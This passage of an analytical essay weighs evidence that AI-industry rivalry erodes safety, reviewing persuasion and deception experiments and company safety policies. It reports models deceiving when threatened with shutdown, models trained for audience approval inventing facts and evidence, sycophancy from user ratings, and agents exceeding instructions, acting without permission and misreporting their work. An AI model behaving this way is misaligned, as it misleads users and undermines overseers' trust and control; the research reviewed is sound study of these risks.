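No AI-race experiment seems to have included a comparison group without a rival yet. Earlier laboratory contests come closer to measuring the effect of rivalry. Domingos and Han's review of these contests found that people often take more risks when doing so helps them beat others, when they are unlikely to win, and when the winner takes more of the reward. These findings support the first link in a general way, but the players rarely had to trade safety for progress over several rounds.

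Hill and Stein's survey of structural biologists is still the most useful comparison, because they asked professionals about their own kind of work and varied how likely a rival was. Biologists who expected a rival planned to finish much sooner but to skip few checks. If AI developers are similar, competition would speed up releases more than it would reduce testing.

One experiment with AI models includes a condition without competition, although the experiment isn't about developing AI. In *Lying to Win* (2026), models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B played a guessing game in which they could deceive the other player. Some instructions put nothing at stake, others defined winning and losing, and others threatened the model with shutdown. No model deceived when nothing was at stake or when the instructions only defined winning and losing, but the threat of shutdown led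 some models to deceive. These were older models that nobody had trained to win the game, and training a model on an audience's approval could have a different effect.

### Boards and executives

The people in the race game had two minutes for each choice and played for a prize of £2. They couldn't talk to their rival, and nobody would hold them responsible for their choices. A company's board can spend weeks on a decision, take legal advice and negotiate with competitors, and it has to answer to shareholders. These differences could make boards more careful than the players, but directors may also feel far more pressure because they could lose a business. The experiment can't show which effect is larger, so the 56% shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how often a real company would choose speed over safety.

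The tendency to copy a rival is more likely to apply to company boards. Domingos and Han point out that similar copying is common in other repeated games, so it doesn't seem to depend on the details of this one. But players in the experiment saw each other's choices after every round, while companies often can't see what a rival has done about safety. A board may know only that a competitor has released a product.

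Some role-playing games come closer to how companies make decisions. In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game first developed in 2018, participants act as governments and technology companies racing to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports what the game's three senior facilitators said they had learned from running it, when questioned by an expert in drawing out people's judgements. They thought such races were destabilising. They may be right, but every game included a race, so they had no games without one for comparison.

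Researchers can also experiment on real companies. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark* describes a study of roughly 3,000 Italian firms, conducted within a regular Bank of Italy survey. The researchers corrected some randomly chosen firms' mistaken beliefs about how far their competitors had adopted new technology, to test whether the firms would change their own plans. Although the study was about adopting technology rather than taking care, the same design could test the first link if researchers told some AI companies how much testing their rivals do and then asked about their own release plans. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, such a study would have to include smaller companies or question individual managers.

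The experiments with AI models are even weaker evidence of how directors behave, but they could matter if companies consult models about such decisions. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) raises the possibility that developers will use AI agents to help draft governance guidelines. In its simulations, models played regulators, developers and users. The developers and regulators tended to behave better when users trusted them fully than when trust was conditional. This is odd if conditional trust is supposed to keep companies honest, and it may reflect the game's design. Pham and colleagues' results suggest a more practical concern, that a board asking a model whether to skip a safety test might get a different answer depending on whether the question described the company as cautious or bold.

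## Experiments in which AI models compete for an audience

A model can learn to mislead people even if no developer's board chooses speed over safety. If its training rewards it for winning customers, and customers can't tell which claims are true, a false claim that sells earns the same reward as a true one. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this by training two small open-weight models to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. The bargain in the title is that models gain an audience at the expense of honesty. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025) traces the title to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about races to the bottom.

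### How the training works

The two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, have about eight billion parameters each and are small enough to train on a single graphics processor. They wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task used 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

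Suppose the product is a protective case for a Garmin smartwatch. Training goes as follows.

1. The model reads the product description and writes two pitches. Its instructions tell it to stay true to the description.
2. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays 20 shoppers with different personalities. (One of the characters it could play was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.) Each shopper reads both pitches, but not the description, then writes down some thoughts and picks one.
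3. The researchers keep the pitch that most shoppers picked, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and discard the other.
4. After doing this for every product, they train the model to make texts like the winning ones more likely.

Researchers call this method *rejection fine-tuning*. El and Zou also tried a method they call *text feedback*, in which the model learns to predict the shoppers' thoughts as well.

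Before training, the model's pitch for a Garmin case didn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch included the phrase "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it included "soft and flexible silicone material". The product description didn't mention silicone, so the claim was a guess, though it may well be true. The model was instructed not to make such guesses, but the shoppers couldn't check the pitches, and training kept the ones they liked.

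Something similar happened with an article about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, which reported at least 78 deaths. The model's post gave no death toll before training, the correct one after rejection fine-tuning, and a toll of 80 after text feedback.

### The headline numbers

To measure success, El and Zou had the simulated audience choose between texts from the trained and untrained versions of each model. A larger model, GPT-4o, judged the texts for false or harmful content. The abstract pairs gains with harms, but in some pairs the gain and the harm come from different models or training methods.

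| Claim in the abstract | Source of the gain | Source of the harm | Share of texts flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3% more sales, 14.0% more deceptive marketing | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback | 2.28% and 2.60% |
| 4.9% more votes, 22.3% more disinformation | Llama, text feedback | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.70% and 6.97% |
| 4.9% more votes, 12.5% more populist rhetoric | Llama, text feedback | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 26.69% and 30.01% |
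| 7.5% more engagement, 188.6% more disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% and 4.79% |
| 7.5% more engagement, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour | Qwen, text feedback | Qwen, text feedback | 1.60% and 1.86% |

The gains are percentage-point increases in how often a simulated audience chose the trained model, not increases in sales or votes. For example, "6.3% more sales" means that simulated shoppers picked the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time, which is 6.3 percentage points, or 12.5%, above an even split. The harms, however, are relative increases from a low starting rate. Deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%, which is an increase of 0.3 percentage points.

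When each gain is paired with the harm from the same model and method, the harm can be smaller or larger than the abstract suggests. In sales, Llama gained 6.3 points with rejection fine-tuning while deceptive pitches rose by 5.7%, not the 14.0% given in the abstract. In elections, the version of Llama that gained 4.9 points produced 26.2% more disinformation, a larger increase than the abstract suggests, and 8.5% more populist rhetoric.

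The 188.6% rise in social media disinformation happened only in Qwen. In Llama, the share of posts with disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% after the same training, although the audience still slightly preferred the trained model's posts. El and Zou report an average rise of 71.1% across both models and methods. That figure averages percentage changes, so it gives a lot of weight to Qwen's low starting point. The average share of posts with disinformation rose only from 4.7% to 5.2%, or about 11%.

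The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is especially fragile because it comes entirely from one of the three times GPT-4o judged the pitches. In the other two rounds, GPT-4o flagged exactly 2.54% both before and after training. Qwen's rise in social media disinformation is much steadier, since the rate roughly tripled in every round. However, repeating the judging shows only how consistent the judge is, not whether repeating the training would have the same effect.

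Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of El and Zou's experiments. An editor who reads Language Log mocked the "spurious precision" of figures like 188.6%. El and Zou kept those figures in the abstract listed by ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

### What the judge counted

GPT-4o checked for disinformation by looking for any number or quantitative claim that wasn't in the source. This test would flag a campaign statement that added a correct unemployment rate but miss a post that invented a quotation without numbers. Populist rhetoric meant phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken", which may be divisive without being false.

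El and Zou compared the judge's verdicts with human ones on 100 texts, 20 for each kind of harm, and the two agreed on 88. This suggests that the judge's verdicts were generally reasonable. But the sample for deceptive marketing included only ten honest pitches, too few to show whether the judge wrongly flags one honest pitch in fifty. That error rate could account for most of the 2.28% of pitches that GPT-4o flagged before training.

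The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with shoppers, voters and users described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often, and on average deceptive marketing rose by 18% and populist rhetoric by 19%. Disinformation in elections didn't rise on average, and social media disinformation fell in three of the four combinations of model and training method. Models can therefore become more popular without making more unsupported numerical claims.

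El and Zou also asked real people to choose between pitches by the trained and untrained versions of Llama. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% among simulated shoppers. The statistical test assumes the choices are independent, but the same 38 people made about 24 each, so the result is less certain than it looks. It still suggests that the training made the pitches more persuasive to people as well as to GPT-4o-mini.

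This check doesn't show that people preferred the false claims. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the trained Llama's pitches. Even if all of those had won every comparison, they would account for 1.3 points of the 5.9-point gain in simulation. Unless GPT-4o missed many misleading pitches, most of the gain came from something else, such as livelier writing. These numbers fit better with dishonesty as a side effect than with the "bargain" in the title, which suggests that models had to give up honesty to win.

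### The missing comparison

El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones. They didn't train any model without a rival, so their results can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of training for approval. The rival in training was another draft by the same model, so a monopolist could follow the same procedure by trying two versions of an advertisement on its customers and keeping the more popular one.

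A better test would train two copies of a model to sell a product. The first would learn from whether shoppers buy the product when it is the only one on offer, and the second from whether they choose it over a competitor's. If the second copy made more false claims, competition would be the likely reason. Adding a third and a fourth seller would show whether more competitors lead to more false claims.

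The closest substitute for the missing comparison is an experiment in which the model had no rival. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Another model played a juror, and the prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror moved towards a conviction. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so invented evidence was fairly easy to identify. When the juror began with only a 10% belief in conviction, training raised the number of invented claims from about one per trial to more than six.

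A model trained as a prosecutor with no competitor learned to invent evidence, so training a model to change minds can produce many false claims even without competition. This is a reason to doubt that competition caused the falsehoods in El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain*. But we can't subtract this effect from their results to find the effect of a rival, because the tasks, training methods and definitions of a false claim all differ.

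Competition might still increase misinformation by making the audience harder to persuade. Wei and colleagues found that trained prosecutors used false information in 73% of trials when the juror began undecided, and in nearly all trials when the juror began sceptical. A shopper with a good offer from another company may resemble the sceptical juror. This is speculative because the experiment varied only the juror's starting opinion.

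Wei and colleagues also asked the models whether their own invented claims were true according to the evidence. The models got worse at recognising their inventions as training went on, so some of the false claims were probably mistakes rather than deliberate lies. "Misinformation" may therefore be a better word than El and Zou's "disinformation".

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had six larger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bid against separate rivals for clients' work. Each bidder had information about its real skills and costs, but the client saw only what the bidder claimed. After a session, a model could review what had happened and rewrite its strategy. When the rules allowed deception, Qwen3-Max-Preview's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after it revised its strategy, and it also made more false claims.

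Ying and colleagues conclude that competition pushes models towards deception as they adapt. But all the bidders in their experiments had a rival, and a lone bidder might exaggerate just as much to get the job. In single-round bids, the models already made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions when the instructions didn't mention deception. Explicit permission to deceive made the models lie more but didn't reliably help them win, so they may have overestimated how much lying would help.

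### Whether persuasion lowers accuracy

Experiments with real people provide better evidence on whether a more persuasive model has to be less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, in which 19 models talked to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The researchers recorded people's opinions on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

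One of their training methods resembles El and Zou's. They trained a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With two open-weight Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and slightly reduced the share of accurate claims, by 2.2 percentage points.

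The result depended on the training method. When Hackenburg and colleagues instead trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points and their persuasiveness hardly changed.

Instructions mattered more than either method. Models were most persuasive when told to focus on facts and evidence, but this also made some of them much less accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with others. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

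The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one Llama model to use fabricated information, and it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. Across the study, persuasion rose with the total number of checkable claims, and inaccurate claims added nothing beyond their contribution to that total. A model that tries to pack more facts into a conversation may run out of true ones. Similarly, the flagged claims in El and Zou's sales pitches were too rare to explain most of the gain.

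A much smaller study, *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), tested GPT-4o-mini in debates with 33 people, where it used invented statistics and arguments tailored to each person. The model had a 51% chance of shifting someone's opinion, compared with 32% for a fixed text written by a human. But it could also reply to objections and knew something about the person, so the difference doesn't show how much the invented statistics helped.

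Accuracy can also vary with the position a model defends. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland, and those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. David Rand, a senior author of both this study and Hackenburg and colleagues' study, pointed out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that accurate claims can still mislead by omission. Counting false claims may therefore understate how misleading a persuasive model is.

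All these people took part in a conversation that researchers had arranged. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot for several months. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

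The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open attempt to persuade a separate group at the end of the study moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimate that the hidden persuasion would change one vote in a hundred and the open attempt would change 21. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy to create more openings.

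Most of the political conversations with chatbots that take place in laboratory studies wouldn't happen otherwise, so the results probably overstate how much a company could change opinions by secretly altering its chatbot's instructions. The study is less informative about sales pitches and social media posts, which reach people who didn't ask for them. It also measured changes in opinion, but people can come to believe a false claim without changing their view of a policy.

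### Rivalry among users and among developers

The competitors in *Moloch's Bargain* are sellers, candidates and influencers who use AI. Two shops selling watch cases would each want the more persuasive pitch even if one company had a monopoly on AI models. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about the third link, from models to misinformation. It shows how ordinary commercial use could produce false claims, but not whether competition between developers makes those claims more common.

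The mechanism could still apply to developers, because many of them train chatbots on user ratings. A user picks one of two answers, and the developer trains the model to write more answers like it. The user takes the place of the shopper, and an invented detail that makes an answer sound more helpful can win in the same way. OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering ChatGPT update in 2025, which suggests that user approval can distort a model in practice.

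Hackenburg and colleagues came across a possible example. When they told two versions of GPT-4o to persuade people, the March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. They attribute the difference to changes in how OpenAI trained the model after its initial training on text. OpenAI didn't publish the details of that later training, so we can't tell whether user ratings caused the drop in accuracy, let alone whether pressure from rivals did.

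There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect among developers. El and Zou point out that real users have outside knowledge and can punish a model for making things up. Users don't necessarily reward manipulation either. People were somewhat less willing to keep using Conlon and Schwardmann's especially sycophantic chatbot than the ordinary one. Velez and colleagues found that people whose chatbot had been quietly arguing with them were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they didn't send noticeably fewer messages during the study. These reactions would help only where users notice a problem, and an invented fact is often harder to notice than flattery.

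Competition could affect how developers balance approval against accuracy. Wei and colleagues tried penalising their prosecutors for invented evidence and other manipulative tactics. This cut the use of such tactics by more than half, but the prosecutors were also less persuasive than those trained without a penalty. A developer afraid of losing users might choose a smaller penalty than a monopolist would. However, prosecutors that first learned from a stronger model's honest examples lost less persuasiveness, and their manipulation fell by a similar or larger amount. Training models to recognise false claims made them much better at spotting fabrications, but they still used manipulative tactics almost as often.

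Developers also decide what their customers may do with a model. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI refused the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks. A company under pressure from rivals might drop such restrictions to keep customers. But a campaign could use an open-weight model instead, and each of El and Zou's training runs took one or two hours on a single processor.

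Results from small models may not apply to the best current ones. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compared models in customer-service scenarios. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models El and Zou used, deceived customers in many kinds of service, whereas Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 rarely did so in most. These models weren't trained to win over an audience for the test, so it doesn't show how they would behave after such training. Size and age don't fully explain the differences, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much newer model than Llama-3.1-8B, also deceived widely. All these models come from companies with strong competitors, so competition alone can't explain why some deceive customers and others rarely do.

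## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

AI companies have billions at stake, far more than the £2 that players had in the race game. Unlike the players, some have also published rules for when they would hold a model back, so we can see what they changed and the reasons they gave. Most of these rules concern catastrophes such as biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. They are therefore evidence about the first link, from rivalry to carelessness, but offer little evidence about everyday fraud or false news.

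### GPT-4 and the forecasters

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model in March 2023, names "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards" as a particular concern. OpenAI gave this concern as one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch.

OpenAI worried that an impressive release would lead its rivals to speed up. It recruited forecasters with strong records in prediction contests and asked how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch would affect the pace of AI development. They predicted that either a further six-month delay or a quieter launch would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI didn't wait the extra six months, and it didn't publish the size of the predicted effects, so we can't tell whether waiting would have had a large benefit or a negligible one.

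OpenAI reported that this preparation made GPT-4 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for prohibited content. But some of the public used an early version before this work ended. Microsoft confirmed on the day GPT-4 launched that its new Bing chatbot, which had insulted Matt O'Brien, had been running on that version for about five weeks. So the race that Hinton described had already led to earlier access for some users.

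A footnote in the system card cites OpenAI's charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. Two years after the system card, OpenAI wrote a rule for situations in which a rival is careless.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. If another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards, the version of 15 April 2025 allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires of its own models in the same area of capability. The public announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out four conditions for doing so.

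- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed.
- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and OpenAI normally required a 9. If a rival released an equally capable model with a 3, OpenAI could go down to 4 but not to 2. Two companies that both followed this rule could never undercut each other. But one company that ignored it could lead the others to lower their safeguards almost to its level, provided they judged that doing so added little risk.

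That judgement is the weak point because it is open to the same objection as the defence that a rival would supply the tool anyway.

When OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the "baseline risk" from comparable models that other companies have already released. The framework does not require any of the four conditions for this judgement.

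Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had released something similar, although it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) confirms the old limit. Part of the apparent loosening comes from a change in definitions, because the old limit applied to a model's risk after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do before them. A dangerous but well-protected model could have scored "medium" under the old rules and would count as "high" under the new ones.

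OpenAI said it made the update because stronger models would need better-planned safeguards, because it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up, and because it had learned from experience. It also mentioned the growing number of frontier developers, but as a reason to share safety work.

OpenAI's clause about rivals is direct evidence that the company thinks a competitor's carelessness could justify weakening OpenAI's own safeguards. It doesn't show that OpenAI has weakened any of them, because a company can go years without using a permission it has given itself.

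### Persuasion leaves the list and partly returns

The same update removed persuasion from the risks OpenAI tracks under the framework. To stay on the list, a risk had to be able to kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm also had to be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't qualify, and that it would instead restrict the use of its tools for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigate influence operations.

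*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, objected that the old framework had described a "critical" level of persuasion that no society could cope with, even with advance warning. It argued that a company should track such risks long before they become problems. OpenAI held that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In practice, the change moved the main check on persuasion from before a model's release to afterwards.

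OpenAI didn't name competition as a reason for adopting the criteria, and a monopolist that wanted to run fewer tests before each release could have adopted them too. Whatever the reason, the criteria would exclude most of the harm from misinformation and cybercrime that competition is said to cause. For example, the savings stolen from a thousand pensioners would fall far below the threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars.

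OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new Californian and European rules. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, and loss of control over a model. It also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.

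OpenAI has defined levels of danger for the other three risks, but it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. Its older policy, the Preparedness Framework, continues alongside the new one, and OpenAI (2026) said that it "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks.

### Shorter tests

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that OpenAI released its updated framework in April 2025, shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The *Financial Times* had reported that month, citing eight people familiar with the process, that staff and outside testers now had days to examine some new models, down from months. It linked the change to pressure to keep a competitive edge. OpenAI replied that automated tests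 had made its evaluations more efficient and that it was confident in its methods.

There had been a similar complaint about GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. According to the *Washington Post*, safety staff had about a week to run their tests and felt pressure to meet the launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff.

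If these accounts are right, they are the closest evidence in the record to showing the first link, because they describe reduced testing and connect it to rivals. Reduced testing would also be more worrying than the response of the structural biologists Hill and Stein studied, who planned to skip few checks.

But the accounts depend heavily on anonymous sources, and shorter testing isn't necessarily worse. Automated tests can put thousands of questions to a model in an afternoon, and a model that differs little from its predecessor may need less checking. Automation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

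### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon noticed that ChatGPT was praising even their bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In early May, it said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the signal that limited flattery.

Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI's other tests looked good and users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. None of the tests it used to approve a launch measured flattery, and the company promised to add tests that do.

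OpenAI's explanation didn't mention competitors. The episode fits the mechanism in El and Zou's experiments, but a monopolist that judged its product by user ratings could have made the same mistake. Users' quick ratings helped cause the problem, but their complaints and public mockery also helped end it within a few days.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic linked its own rules to its rivals more clearly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had publicly committed the company to holding back any model that could cause a catastrophe, at the training stage as well as at release, until the company had measures to keep the risk acceptable. The 2026 rewrite kept some unconditional promises, such as maintaining existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but turned several more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic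 would not commit to following alone.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes this change to a collective-action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the industry's pace, and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *TIME* that the company saw no sense in binding only itself while "competitors are blazing ahead".

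Some of the policy's promises to delay now depend on what rivals are doing. These promises cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

| Anthropic's position | What it has promised |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| It has no clear lead, but all its close rivals have strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
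| It has no clear lead, and a close rival has weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though it may still choose to |

The last row describes a close race against a careless rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such a race is the dangerous kind when everyone knows who is ahead. A promise to delay would be most valuable there, but a company would also lose the most by keeping it.

Anthropic (2026) also gave explanations other than competition. It wrote that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it harder to persuade anyone else to act. It added that governments had moved slowly and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some safeguards might also be beyond any single company. For example, the research organisation RAND had described security that could stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".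 This last obstacle would exist even without competition, but a company without rivals could at least wait until someone had overcome it.

### What changed in practice

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company lowered none of its existing safeguards. Older versions of the policy also had an escape clause. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second extended this to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

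For this reason, Williams and Freund see the change partly as a move from high starting standards, which Anthropic could lower if rivals were careless, to lower ones, which it will raise if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. Readers discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether earlier descriptions of the policy had implied that Anthropic would pause alone.

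Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think admitting this is better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't honour. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. But Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also note that Anthropic dropped references to cyber operations from the new version without explanation. It had been assessing these operations but had never made them a formal risk category.

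Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February without restoring the old commitment. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which Anthropic (2026) says was also true of the February version. Later that month it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports. In July it promised to disclose when it had removed material from a public report, but it also stopped guaranteeing the full text to all staff with regular clearance, and now must give it to at least 200 employees.

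Competition can also spread precautions. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023. If a rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at a similar cost, the company now promises to make a significant effort to match it. The promise covers only cheap improvements, and Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a model to make them.

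### A pause and a withheld model

Some company leaders, including Hassabis and Amodei at Davos, have openly said they would like to go slower. According to Semafor's summary, both men think no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

By September, Amodei had become one of the most outspoken advocates of a slowdown, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also called for one. Calling for a slowdown is easy, and a company might do it because it wants regulators to restrain its rivals. These statements are still first-hand testimony that competition makes it harder to slow down.

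OpenAI made a larger sacrifice that month. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, for instance by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

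On 28 September OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for launch in October. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons. In tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

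This is good evidence that competition doesn't always force a company to release what it has built, but it is weaker evidence about misuse. A model that misreports its own work deceives paying customers, who may leave, so commercial pressure partly favored caution. Customers who ask a model for fraudulent letters have no such reason to leave when it writes them well.

OpenAI was also under intense public scrutiny, and it made the announcement a day before a meeting of AI executives at the White House. The delay was short, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was publicly available by early December. We don't know how long OpenAI would have waited without competitors.

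AI companies sometimes show restraint together. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography but withheld their methods. Restraint is not always voluntary, since the US government had limited some releases that summer.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Each company agreed to introduce "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check whether they worked, and have a board committee review the results. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised it before.

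The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took the accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation for major developers, although, according to the text, lawmakers might later turn its steps into law.

The accord also does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Trump promised the same day that he would never "stifle the growth" of the technology, and he described a race with China with no second place. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

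Trump told reporters that the companies would also be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. But under the duties that Rugaber and colleagues describe, auditors report their findings to each company's own board. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can slow down safely only if they find out soon enough whether their rivals have slowed down too, and they wouldn't learn that from audits they never see. The accord might still improve safeguards without slowing anyone down, which is roughly what Gan's calculations suggest.

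Experts disagreed about the accord's value. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it aimed to balance regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that companies should be trusted so much to police themselves. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that reducing the harm would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that he blamed for unsafe decisions.

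All six signatories are American, so the accord does not cover Chinese developers of open-weight models. Even if the signatories kept every promise, criminals could use the Chinese models instead.

### Resignations and ratings

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to the newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, speaking for himself, but considered current models low-risk.

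David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October. He called its culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

The resignations make it more plausible that something was wrong with how these companies handled safety, because people in these jobs see far more of a company's work than outsiders do. But people who resign in protest aren't a random sample of the staff. The resignations also don't show that competition was the cause, since a company without rivals can have a bad culture too.

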